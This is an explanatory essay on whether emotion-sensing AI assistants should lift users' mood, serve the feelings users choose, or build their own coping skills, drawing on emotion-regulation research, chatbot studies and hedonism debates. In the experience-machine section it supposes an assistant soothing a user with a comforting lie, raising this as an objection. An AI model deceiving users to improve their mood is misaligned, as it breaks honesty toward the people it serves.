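# Should AI assistants improve users' mood or support their own emotion regulation?

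## How people regulate their feelings and how an assistant can take part

An affect-sensing assistant is an AI assistant that infers how its user feels from text, voice, face or body signals and adapts its replies accordingly. Its designers could aim to improve the user's mood, to help the user reach an emotional state they choose, or to strengthen the user's ability to manage feelings without help. These aims can differ because people sometimes want to stay angry or worried for a while, and someone who gets comfort from an assistant every evening may or may not become better at finding it alone. Psychologists have studied how people manage their feelings since the early 1980s under the name emotion regulation, and most of the terms in the debate about assistants come from their work.

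Many people already take their feelings to general-purpose chatbots. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and a third of that group think of the bot as a friend. This broad category includes people who rehearse a romantic conversation or ask for advice on a big decision, as well as people who want comfort. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a figure more specific to emotional support. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, and the share is almost half among users with severe psychological distress. The similarity between the two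 percentages means little, because one survey counts internet users and the other counts AI users. Half of the people in the Elon survey who use chatbots this way said that it makes them feel better when they are stressed or angry, as Kim (2026) reported from South Korea in *I Like You Better than People*. Such general impressions are weaker evidence than ratings from before and after a particular conversation.

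### Affect, mood and emotion

Affect, the broadest of the terms, is how good or bad, and how calm or stirred up, a person feels. Psychologists call the first dimension valence and the second arousal. Petrova and Gross, in *Emotion Regulation in Self and Others*, count emotions, moods, stress responses and impulses (such as to eat or to stay on the couch) as kinds of affect, because each involves a quick sense that something is good or bad for oneself.

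An emotion, such as anger at a colleague, is comparatively brief and is about something. It shows up in the body and in behaviour as well as in how the person feels. A mood lasts longer, affects the person's experience as a whole, and often has no cause the person could name. *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) compares mood to climate and emotions to weather, a comparison borrowed from psychiatry's diagnostic manual.

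When people talk about an assistant improving someone's mood, they usually mean momentary mood, which is affect at a single point in time and is briefer than a mood in the strict sense. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people how they feel. In *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, for instance, participants received the question "how are you feeling right now?" on their phones about every 90 minutes for a week and answered on a scale from −10 (very negative) to +10 (very positive).

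In the dominant account in this field, emotions arise in a sequence. A person encounters a situation, attends to part of it, appraises what they noticed in light of their goals, and responds. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of an employee whose boss criticises them. The employee focuses on the boss's angry eyes, expects to be dismissed, flushes, and apologises. The apology softens the boss, which creates a new situation, and the sequence starts again.

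### The process model

Gross (1998) defined emotion regulation as whatever people do to influence which emotions they have, when they have them, how they experience them, and how much they show them. This includes strengthening an emotion as well as weakening one, and it includes things people do without noticing. The definition also doesn't assume that regulation is good. It covers the mental habits that let a surgeon operate without distress, even though the same habits can let a soldier kill without distress.

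Emotion regulation requires a goal. Petrova and Gross give the example of a teenager who learns that his dream college has rejected him, goes straight to a friend's birthday party, and feels less sad because of the company. This isn't regulation, because nobody set out to cheer him up. By the same test, a chatbot that happens to improve someone's mood while fixing their spreadsheet is not regulating their emotions. An assistant designed to detect sadness and respond to it probably is, though it is debatable whether the goal belongs to the assistant or to its makers.

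Gross's process model sorts the ways people regulate their emotions into five families, according to the point in the emotional sequence at which each has its main effect. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* uses the example of a frightening film, which illustrates all five.

- Situation selection is choosing which situations to enter or avoid. A nervous viewer picks a comedy instead.
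- Situation modification is changing a situation from inside it. The viewer turns on the lights or mutes the sound.
- Attentional deployment is directing attention within the situation, or away from it. The viewer closes their eyes.
- Cognitive change is altering what the situation means. The viewer remembers that it is only a film. The best-known form is reappraisal, in which a person changes an emotion by reinterpreting what gave rise to it.
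- Response modulation is acting on the response once it has begun. The viewer takes deep breaths or forces a smile.

Most of these families include strategies that do more harm than they first appear to. A shy person who avoids parties feels less anxious that night but may end up isolated. Rumination, or dwelling on one's own unhappiness, belongs to the attention family and makes depression longer and more severe. In the experiments Gross reviewed, hiding an emotion, a form of response modulation, lowered people's reported amusement but not their disgust or sadness, and it increased activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. Reappraisal worked better, in that people whom experimenters led to reinterpret unpleasant films reported less negative emotion, although their physical responses to extremely disgusting films did not always decrease.

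The model shows where people can intervene, but Gross acknowledged that it left open how well the different interventions work. Petrova and Gross hold that whether any strategy is good or bad depends on how well it fits the situation. Changing an upsetting situation may be best when something can improve it, while changing how one thinks about it may be best when little can be done.

Later versions of the model add the decisions people make before and while using a strategy. A person notices a gap between the emotion they have and the one they want, called their emotion goal, and decides whether to do anything about it. If they do, they choose a strategy, turn it into a specific thought or action, and monitor whether it is working so that they can switch or stop. The goal is usually a more pleasant emotion, but Gross mentions bill collectors who work up their own anger to get debtors to pay.

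Martínez-Priego, Poveda García-Noblejas and Roca (2024), in *Strategies and goals in Emotion Regulation models*, reviewed 139 articles from 2019 to 2023 and found ten models of emotion regulation. The process model was one of the two most commonly used. The goals in these models were mostly hedonic (feeling better) or instrumental (using an emotion for some other purpose). The researchers also found that the models had largely dropped an older idea, which they trace to Aristotle, that managing one's feelings is part of growing as a person. An assistant built on the standard models could easily leave this idea out too.

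### Help from other people

Intrinsic emotion regulation is regulating one's own feelings. Extrinsic emotion regulation is trying to change someone else's, as when a friend calms someone down after an argument. (Petrova and Gross now prefer "self-focused" and "other-focused".) A single conversation often involves both. Someone who phones a friend to calm down is regulating their own emotions by social means, and the friend who helps is regulating the caller's. The same applies when a user opens a chatbot to talk about something that is bothering them.

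In 1998 Gross wanted to keep regulating other people's emotions out of the definition of emotion regulation, because the motives and goals could be so different from those for regulating one's own. The concern is fair, since a helper has to guess what the other person feels and have an idea of how they should feel. Petrova and Gross point out that this idea may reflect what the helper thinks the other person wants, the helper's own purposes, or both. For example, a parent who distracts a child from a scary scene may mostly want a quiet evening.

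People often try to influence someone else's feelings or use someone else to influence their own. In *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, Tran, Greenaway and colleagues (2023) asked 171 people each evening for a week about the day's most significant social interaction. At least once that week, 85% had made such an attempt, and attempts occurred in 54% of the interactions. People tried to affect others' feelings (47%) more often than they turned to others for help with their own (29%), and when they did turn to others, they wanted to feel better 93% of the time. A second study asked 239 people several times a day about the interaction they had just had, and found attempts in 44% of interactions. Both samples were more than 70% women, and the figures don't show how often the attempts worked.

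People have good reasons for relying on others to help regulate their emotions. Reeck, Ames and Ochsner (2016), in *The Social Regulation of Emotion*, note that people often misjudge where their own emotions come from, and that an onlooker can be more accurate. Emotion also brings on thoughts that match it and disrupts the prefrontal brain systems that support self-control, so people are worst at regulating their emotions when they most need to. Infants cannot do it alone at all. Petrova and Gross describe how caregivers do all the soothing at first, then gradually hand it over as the child becomes able to do it. At each point the caregiver chooses how much to hand over. For example, a parent can give an upset child another way to see what happened, or encourage the child to find one.

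People can do some of this through text alone, which matters for chatbots. In *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication*, Nozaki and Mikolajczak had 360 people in Japan write letters to fictional pen pals, such as one grieving for a dog and another who had just lost a job and had a child to support. Two raters counted the strategies in each letter, and twelve others judged how much it would help. In a second study, people posted their own troubles on a forum and rated the replies, which is a more convincing test because the raters were the people who needed comfort. In both studies, reappraisal and empathic responding (conveying understanding, validation and care) were linked to better ratings. In the forum study, reappraisal and practical advice helped with milder feelings but had no detectable effect on intense ones.

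### The loop an assistant runs

An affect-sensing assistant carries out extrinsic regulation in a loop. It takes in signals, infers an emotional state, chooses a reply and observes the effect, which it uses as input for the next round. Reeck and colleagues describe nearly the same steps in human helpers, who identify the other person's emotion, judge whether it is far enough from a desired state to warrant action, select a strategy and carry it out. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for voice models, takes its cycle directly from Gross. Its premise is that a system that recognises an emotion must still decide explicitly how its reply should regulate that emotion.

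In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a full version of the loop and gave it to 19 young adults in the United States for two weeks. The user types or speaks an account of an event. A language model, prompted to follow the steps of appraisal, estimates the user's valence, arousal and sense of control, the intensity of the emotion, and how far the user can control the situation. The system uses intensity to balance immediate relief against reappraisal, and controllability to decide whether to work on the situation or on how the user sees it. It picks from four of Gross's five families, leaving out situation selection. Over about ten turns, it asks about the event and acknowledges the feeling before suggesting something to do. Afterwards, it estimates the user's state again from the transcript. It stores wrong guesses, corrections and outcomes in a short memory for use in later sessions.

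The suggestions were modest. One participant was advised to start with the easiest part of a task, another to take a snack break, a third to weigh their self-blame against the work they had already done, and a fourth to take a few breaths before an exam.

Participants also rated their own feelings before and after each of 1,093 sessions, so Quan and colleagues could check the system's estimates. The estimates tracked valence, or how good or bad people felt, much better than how stirred up they were. On a nine-point scale, self-rated valence rose by about half a point on average. It rose by 1.3 points in sessions that began at 4 or below and fell by 0.1 in sessions that began at 7 or above. Some of that pattern would probably appear without an assistant, because bad moments pass and a higher rating tends to follow a low one. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the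 change the assistant caused. One participant thought just writing a problem down made it feel smaller. The researchers found no difference among the four families in how much valence rose, but with 19 participants they could have missed one.

Even with good sensors, a loop like this also needs a goal, because detecting that a user is angry does not determine whether it should calm them, help them use the anger, or leave the anger alone. One participant said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you."

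### One evening and three measures

Suppose a user has just learned that a colleague got the promotion she had expected to get. She is angry, and she is meeting her manager in the morning. That evening, she tells an assistant all of this.

The assistant could draw a reply from any family of strategies in the process model. It could suggest that she postpone the meeting, or that she write to the manager tonight and ask for the criteria behind the decision, so that the conversation starts from facts. It could recommend a film and an early night. It could suggest that the decision may have been due to the budget rather than her work, or guide her through some slow breathing. Or it could just tell her that this is a rotten thing to hear. Which reply is best depends on what one measures, and three measures deserve serious consideration.

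One is how she feels right after the reply. This is easy to measure by asking her to rate her mood before and after, as in the PAIR trial, and taking the difference.

Another measure is how close the reply brings her to the state she wants to be in. Suppose she rates her anger at 8 out of 10 and wants to walk into the meeting at about 5, angry enough not to back down but calm enough not to shout. A reply that takes her to 1 misses by four points, while one that leaves her at 6 misses by one. She may well feel better at 1 than at 6, so the two measures could rank the replies in opposite orders. Using this measure requires asking her what she wants.

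The last outcome is how well she copes with a later upset without the AI. If a client insults her next month when she has no chatbot to hand, she might choose a sensible way of dealing with it and settle within the hour, or she might stew all weekend. This is by far the hardest of the three outcomes to measure, because it takes weeks, a second upset, and a comparable group of people who had a different assistant or none.

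Here is how three possible replies might fare. The entries are guesses about one imagined person.

| Reply | Affect right after | Closeness to the state she wants | Coping later without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, then a film and an early night | Clearly better | Poor, if the anger is gone by morning | Little change |
| Help turning the anger into two firm questions for the manager | About the same | Good | Some gain, if she writes the questions |
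| Asking her what else could explain the decision, and leaving her to answer | Perhaps worse at first | Uncertain | The best chance of a gain |

The measures can also agree. If she were too upset to think, a few minutes of calming down might make her feel better, bring her closer to the state she wants for the morning, and leave her able to learn from the rest of the conversation. But a designer who records only the first measure can't distinguish that case from one where the user feels better tonight and goes into the meeting with nothing to say. The PAIR trial shows a small sign of the difference. After the two weeks, participants rated the system higher for helping them cope (5.26) than for improving their understanding of their emotions (4.63).

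## The view that an assistant should make people feel better now

The simplest answer to the designers' question is that a good reply leaves the user feeling better. The philosophical case for this starts from hedonism about well-being, the view that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it feels good. Hedonists can agree that friendship, knowledge and promotions matter, but because of how they make lives feel. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave hedonism its best-known form in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain themselves, whereas economists today use it to mean the weight an option carries in people's choices.

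### Adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made Bentham's idea measurable. In *Objective happiness* (1999), he defined a person's happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad its moments felt. He called this "objective" because a fixed rule combines people's reports of their feelings, though the reports themselves are subjective. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis estimate that a waking day contains about 20,000 moments of up to three seconds each. Researchers therefore sample these moments by prompting people at random times to say how they feel.

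Adding such ratings together requires certain conditions. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) sets them out. The scale needs a zero for feelings that are neither good nor bad, so that an extra neutral hour doesn't change the total. Improving a moment must never lower the total. Adding the same amount of pleasure, for the same length of time, to each of two episodes must not change which of them is better. Under these conditions, the total is U = ∫ u(t) dt, where u(t) is how good moment t feels. If the ratings are taken at equal intervals, this amounts to adding them up.

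Suppose someone rates two afternoons every hour on a scale from −10 to +10.

| Afternoon | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Uneven | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |

The steady afternoon counts as better, even though the uneven one had the best hour. Likewise, of two equally long lives, the better one has moments that feel better on average. A comforting conversation contributes to a better life by making some of its moments feel better.

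Looking back, the person might rank the two afternoons the other way round. In experiments with film clips and medical procedures, people judged an episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its end, and they largely ignored how long it lasted. That average is 3 for the steady afternoon and 4 for the uneven one. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, 69% chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Kahneman and colleagues therefore trusted reports made during an experience over judgments made afterwards. A rating at the end of a chatbot conversation is also a judgment made afterwards, so a warm closing line could raise it without making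 the conversation much better.

Kahneman never held that only pleasure and pain matter. The 1997 paper limits its analysis to cases where someone has already judged felt experience to be the right criterion, and Kahneman and Riis accept that people's overall evaluations of their lives also matter, partly because people care deeply about their life story. Someone who wants an assistant to aim only at momentary mood therefore goes further than the psychologists who developed the measure.

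### Practical reasons for choosing this target

Distress is bad while it lasts, so an hour less of it is a gain even if nothing else in the person's life changes. A person can believe this without accepting hedonism. Chatbots can also offer relief when people can't. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found that the Reddit users they studied valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and for sparing them the feeling of burdening someone.

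Momentary feelings also depend strongly on what a person is doing. Kahneman and Riis report a study in which 1,018 working women in Texas reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. The women rated their enjoyment at 4.68 out of 6 while socialising with friends and at 2.15 while dealing only with their boss. Income had almost no correlation with enjoyment over the day (0.05). An assistant can change what a user's next half hour is like, even though it can't do much about their income.

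Mood is also much easier to measure than the alternatives. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt, and an assistant that senses mood is a rough attempt at one. There is some evidence that an observer can judge how someone feels. In a study of colonoscopies, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak and end of those estimates predicted the patients' own later evaluations well (correlation 0.71). Physical pain is probably easier to see than resentment of a colleague, but the PAIR system's estimates of how good or bad people felt were also fairly accurate.

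The last practical argument is that people in a good mood get more done. Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016), in *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, followed more than 28,000 people for an average of 27 days. A French-language phone app asked them at random times how they felt, from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy), and which of 25 activities they were doing. The researchers tested whether mood has no effect on what people choose to do, matters only when it is extreme, or shifts people between short-term and long-term goals. The data fitted the third possibility, which they call hedonic flexibility. People who felt bad tended to choose activities that would cheer them up, while people who felt good tended to choose useful but less pleasant ones.

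The effects of mood on people's activities were modest. Collins's *So You're in a Good Mood* reports that a mood 10 points lower raised the odds of playing sports by 13% and of being out in nature by 9%, while a mood 10 points higher raised the odds of working by 5% and of waiting by 6%. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *A Good Mood Is a Good Motivator*, someone who is particularly upbeat on a Sunday morning is about 30% more likely to clean the flat that afternoon than someone who is particularly unhappy.

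On this evidence, an assistant that cheers someone up in the morning might help them do their tax return in the afternoon, but the researchers didn't change people's moods to see what they would do. Low mood may go with tiredness or poor concentration, which the researchers planned to examine, according to Medical Xpress' *Why do people sacrifice short-term happiness for long-term welfare?* (2016). In an interview with Michael Rucker, Taquet agreed that the idea of good moods freeing people to pursue long-term goals is an interpretation of the data. If the pattern is causal, an assistant that cheers people up may also keep them from going running or seeing the countryside, which people do when they feel bad.

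### What happened when people talked to a chatbot

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a conversation with AI can improve momentary mood. In the study, 334 people in the United States each had three conversations with a chatbot, and 193 others wrote journal entries. The two groups shared twelve topics, including gratitude, a perfect day, guilt, depression and hurt feelings. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with instructions to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to help users explore their emotions. Each conversation lasted about five minutes, and each journal entry took about one. After each conversation or entry, participants rated how happy they were at that moment, from 0 to 100.

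People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was larger for darker topics. The researchers ranked the topics by how happy people were after journaling about them, from gratitude at the top to hurt feelings at the bottom. After adjusting for age, gender, education and depression, they estimated almost no difference for gratitude and a difference of about 18 points for hurt feelings.

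The chatbot's tone may explain part of this. The researchers had a separate copy of GPT-4 score the sentiment of each side's messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot matched the user's tone but stayed more cheerful. On the fitted line, a user who averaged 2 would get replies averaging about 5, and a user who averaged 8 would get replies averaging between 8 and 9. The chatbot therefore had much more room to make users more positive when they were talking about something painful. On negative topics, users' messages became more positive during the conversation, and the chatbot's previous message predicted what they wrote next better than their own previous message did. On positive topics, users' messages became slightly less positive.

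Heffner and colleagues also tested an explanation based on surprise. Earlier research had found that people's happiness from minute to minute depends less on how well things go than on whether they go better than expected. *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a review of this research, describes mood as reflecting the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes. The difference between what a person gets and what they expected is called a prediction error. Heffner and colleagues defined a sentiment prediction error as the sentiment of a message the participant wrote minus its expected sentiment. They set the expected sentiment of the first message at 5, the neutral point, and used the first message's actual sentiment as the expected value for later ones.

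Suppose someone starts a conversation about depression with a message that scores 2, writes messages averaging 4 in the middle, and ends on a 6. The errors are −3, +2 and +4, and the model weights them by 2.20, 0.55 and 0.97. If the weights are read as points on the happiness scale, the combined effect on happiness is −6.6 + 1.1 + 3.9, or −1.6 points. For someone who wrote only the same opening in a journal, the effect would be −6.6. The chatbot user ends up five points higher because their later messages were more positive.

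The model did well on data that wasn't used to fit it. The researchers fitted it to the chatbot conversations, and its predictions for the journal group correlated at 0.47 with people's actual average happiness. But nobody asked the participants what they expected, so the "expectations" are assumptions. People who are starting to feel better will also write more cheerfully, so the model may be tracking the improvement without explaining it.

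The study's design has weaknesses. Participants rated their happiness only after each task, so the study shows that the chatbot group ended up happier than the journal group, but not how much either group changed. Writing for a minute about a time someone hurt you, with no reply, may well make you feel worse. The researchers also appear to have recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random. The chatbot group was nearly eight years older on average and had fewer women (about 43%, against 62% in the journal group). The researchers dropped 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, some for not finishing all three conversations, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to quit. However, the first messages to the chatbot matched the journal entries in length and sentiment, so the groups do seem to have been similar at the start.

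Heffner and colleagues consider well-being a crucial measure for AI developers, because they could train models to improve it directly and stop relying on proxies. They add that a short-term gain may not last, and that a chatbot that steers people towards cheerful subjects might distract them from working through a problem.

### Comfort from AI and comfort from people

When people rate written messages of comfort, AI usually does at least as well as humans. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants that compared messages from three language models with messages from people, in scenarios such as being passed over for a promotion. The AI messages did better in situations involving anger and fear, and equally well for sadness. Participants were not told who had written the messages, though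 many guessed correctly.

Practical advice seems to have been the reason. Messages were more helpful when they included specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a step-by-step way to rethink the situation, whether a person or an AI had written them. Adding or removing an acknowledgement of the person's feelings made no difference to how helpful the messages were. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same research, reports 196 participants in the test of acknowledgement and 188 in the test of practical advice.

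Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, found a similar pattern for verbal harassment. They had 431 people read about an incident, such as receiving the message "You're an idiot" online, along with replies from GPT-4o, laypeople and mental health professionals. Ratings of how well a reply validated the person's feelings averaged 5.25 for the AI, 4.38 for the laypeople and 4.07 for the professionals. The professionals' low score is weak evidence about therapy, because they were writing short replies to people they knew nothing about. In the larger set these replies came from, language models suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping and people suggested 1.3, so the AI may have scored higher partly because it was more thorough. The participants were also imagining the harassment rather than experiencing it.

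*Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* reports four studies, with 3,740 participants, in which GPT-4 was better than trained people at reappraising upsetting situations. Paying people to do better made them spend longer on the task but did not narrow the gap, so effort doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. GPT-4 also did better when participants described their own troubles and got a reply in real time.

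Users of a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, and this knowledge has mixed effects. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from AI. But they may also feel less upset. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 600 people imagine that a supervisor had been rude to them and then listen to a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI. The AI group reported less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73 on a five-point scale) and less stress, apparently because they worried less about being judged.

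That advantage was less clear in real exchanges. In a later experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and received one reply, either from another participant or from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The AI group again worried less about judgement, but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative feelings. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this because the quality of the replies now varied. They also cite work by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

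These experiments make it plausible that a chatbot can comfort someone at least as well as a stranger writing a short message, but they don't compare chatbots with close friends. Sarah Walker, one of the researchers on the Manchester studies, notes that a person who suggests a walk may come along. AI replies also repeat the same structure (*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 2026). People may not mind this in a single reply during an experiment but might if they read one every evening, so the improvement in mood may not last.

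### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked readers of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. While they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If experience were all that mattered, they should plug in for life. Nozick thought that most people would refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

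Hedonists reply that refusing to enter the machine may reflect people's habits more than what is good for them. Readers may not fully believe that the machine would work, or they may be attached to the life they have. Suppose you learned that you were already in the machine, and that your real life was quite different. If you would hesitate to leave, then the intuition doesn't come only from valuing contact with reality. Hedonists can also point out that people often want things that do them no good.

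Another possible reply is that richer ideas of the good life include absorption, intimacy and a sense of purpose, which, as Kahneman and Riis point out, people also feel from moment to moment. A record of experience can therefore include them. This answers the charge that hedonism is only about simple pleasures, but not Nozick's objection, because his machine could also supply a sense of purpose.

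In practice, the objection applies when an assistant could comfort someone with a lie. The user who lost the promotion would feel better if she believed the decision was purely about the budget. If she would never learn the truth, an assistant that aimed only to improve her mood would have no reason not to tell her that. A hedonist can answer that people usually do find out and then feel worse, and that an assistant nobody trusts can't comfort anyone. This is a good argument for honesty in general, but it makes honesty depend on the chance of discovery. Many people would object to the lie even if discovery were impossible.

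### Bad feelings as information

A more everyday objection is that bad feelings are useful. Kahneman and colleagues call pain a "stop" signal that interrupts harmful activities, such as putting weight on an injured foot. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* describes a low mood as reflecting a run of outcomes that were worse than expected, and such a run is worth knowing about. The passed-over employee's anger may be a sign that the process was unfair or that she has no future in this job.

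Comfort could weaken that lesson without removing any facts. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, half had the procedure extended by about a minute of milder discomfort, and they later remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. The aim was to make them more willing to return for another, which is good when the procedure is a useful medical test. An assistant that provides a gentle ending to every bad day at work might similarly make a bad job easier to go back to.

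The hedonist can accept this. An unpleasant warning is worthwhile when it prevents something worse, and the hedonist already counts the later harm because it would also consist of bad moments. Once the person has understood the warning, further distress adds nothing. Someone who knows their foot is broken and has stopped walking on it may as well take a painkiller. This reply seems right in principle, but it would be hard for an assistant to apply, because the assistant would have to work out whether the user has understood what their anger is about before trying to reduce it.

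### One moment or the whole sum

Both replies appeal to how the person will feel later, so a designer who looks only at the next mood rating can't use them. Kahneman's theory doesn't support that designer either, because it gives later moments the same weight as earlier ones. Kahneman and colleagues present this as a safeguard against actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms.

The promotion example shows the difference. The numbers below are invented ratings of the user's feelings, from −10 to +10, over four equal periods from this evening to the end of tomorrow.

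| Reply | Tonight | Tomorrow morning, with the meeting | Tomorrow afternoon | Tomorrow evening | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, then a film and an early night | 3 | −6 | −4 | −2 | −9 |
| Sympathy, then ten minutes on what to ask the manager | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The film would make her feel better tonight than an early night would, but worse over the whole period, so a hedonist, who has no objection to an early night in itself, would favor it here. If the meeting would go the same way whatever she did, the rest of tomorrow would be equally good or bad in both cases, and the film would come out two points ahead.

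An assistant can observe a user's mood tonight but can only guess at tomorrow's, which is probably the best argument for aiming at how people feel now. The improvement tonight is definite, while the later benefits of leaving someone upset may never arrive. It is therefore reasonable to relieve distress unless there is a particular reason to expect harm from doing so. In this case, the meeting the user mentioned is such a reason.

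An assistant built to maximise her mood right after the reply would tell her that this is rotten and that anyone would be angry. It would take her through a few slow breaths, mention that budgets often decide these things, and suggest the film. An assistant built to maximise the sum would begin the same way, since she feels terrible and the relief is worth having. It would then spend ten minutes helping her choose a question for the manager, if that seemed likely to make tomorrow better, and suggest the film afterwards.

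## The view that an assistant should follow the feeling the user chooses

Both assistants at the end of the promotion example are designed to make the user feel as good as possible, either tonight or over the whole period. On a rival view, the user should choose the goal, not the designers. The assistant should help her calm down if she wants to be calm, and help her stay angry if she wants to be angry when she sees her manager. The psychology behind this view comes largely from Maya Tamir of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who studies why people want to feel particular emotions.

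### Motives behind emotion goals

In *Why Do People Regulate Their Emotions?* (2016), Tamir distinguishes a person's emotion goal from their motive for having it. Hedonic motives concern how the emotion itself feels. Tamir sorts the rest, which are instrumental, into four kinds.

- Behavioural motives concern doing something well. A student keeps worrying about an exam because the worry makes her revise.
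- Social motives concern other people. Someone who needs help lets their sadness grow because it will bring a friend round.
- Epistemic motives concern knowledge, including a stable picture of oneself. A person who has been gloomy for years may find gloom reassuringly familiar.
- Eudaimonic motives concern growth or meaning. Someone stays with a painful memory because they think they will be wiser for it.

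Tamir and Millgram (2017), in *Motivated Emotion Regulation*, arrange these ideas in levels, with strategies serving emotion goals and emotion goals serving motives. An assistant that knows only the emotion goal can still suggest the wrong strategy. Two users might both ask for help calming down, one because she hates the feeling and the other because she has to drive home. Half an hour of music that makes her drowsy would suit the first user, but the driver needs to be calm and alert. Knowing the motive also lets an assistant question the goal. If the passed-over employee wants to be angry so that her manager will take her seriously, the assistant could ask whether preparing well would be a better way to achieve that.

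### Anger that people choose

In *Hedonic and Instrumental Motives in Anger Regulation* (2008), Tamir, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross tested whether people would choose an unpleasant emotion because it was useful. According to *The Upside of Anger*, an account from the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers told participants they would play either a shooting game, in which the main aim was to kill enemies, or a game in which they guided a waitress serving customers. Participants then rated how much they would like to do various things before playing, such as listening to anger-inducing music or recalling times when they had been angry.

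People who expected the shooting game preferred activities that would make them angry, while people who expected the waitress game preferred pleasant ones. Expecting to fight did not make exciting activities more attractive, so people weren't just seeking excitement. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to be made angry, excited or neutral, and had them play both games. Angry players killed more enemies than the others, but they were no better at serving customers.

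The experiment shows that people will sometimes accept an unpleasant emotion because it helps them with a task, and that this choice can be sensible. It is weaker evidence about whether anger would help in a meeting with a manager, because a shooting game rewards aggression and a manager may become defensive.

People also report instrumental motives outside the laboratory. Kalokerinos, Tamir and Kuppens (2017), in *Instrumental motives in negative emotion regulation in daily life*, asked 114 people each evening for a week about the most negative event of the day. Participants reported a performance motive (roughly Tamir's behavioural kind) for about one in three events, and social, eudaimonic and epistemic motives for about one in ten each. These figures don't show how often people want to feel bad, because a person with a deadline may want to calm down to work.

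Most of the time, people want to feel better. In *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, Tuck, Taillon and Thompson (2026) surveyed 179 adults up to five times a day for two weeks about the event that had most changed their emotions since the last survey. In 82% of surveys, people wanted to reduce negative emotions, keep or increase positive ones, or both. So in most conversations, an assistant that follows the user's wish and one that tries to cheer the user up will have similar goals.

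The exceptions would be hard to predict from a user's profile. Kalokerinos and her co-authors found that motives varied much more between events in one person's life than between people, and they found few links between motives and personality. Even if an assistant had learned that a user likes to stay angry before a confrontation, it would still have to ask before the next one.

### Feeling good and feeling right

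If people have good reasons for wanting certain emotions, they might be better off feeling them, even when the emotions are unpleasant. Tamir and her colleagues tested this in *The secret to happiness* (2017) with 2,324 people in eight countries, which Psychology in Action's *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?* lists as the United States, Brazil, China, Ghana, Germany, Israel, Poland and Singapore. Participants rated how often they wanted to feel each of 18 emotions, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), and then how often they actually felt it. They also answered questions about well-being and symptoms of depression.

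Suppose two people both rate their anger at 1. One wants it to be at 1, and the other, who thinks she lets people take advantage of her, wants it to be at 3. If only pleasantness mattered, their anger ratings would give no reason to expect either to be happier. If happiness depends on feeling what one wants to feel, the woman who wants more anger should be less happy. The results supported the second prediction. Happier people more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel, including unpleasant ones such as hatred, and this held even among people who wanted more unpleasant emotion than they felt.

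People were also happier on average when they felt more pleasant emotions and fewer unpleasant ones, as Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds* points out. The study can't establish causation, since contented people may come to want whatever they already feel. The ratings covered people's emotions in general, so it is still unclear whether helping someone reach a chosen level of anger on one evening does them any good.

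Tamir and her colleagues credit their prediction to Aristotle, but his standard was stricter. He thought that a good person feels anger at the right people, for the right reasons and to the right degree. Someone can feel the hatred they want to feel without meeting that standard.

### The argument from autonomy

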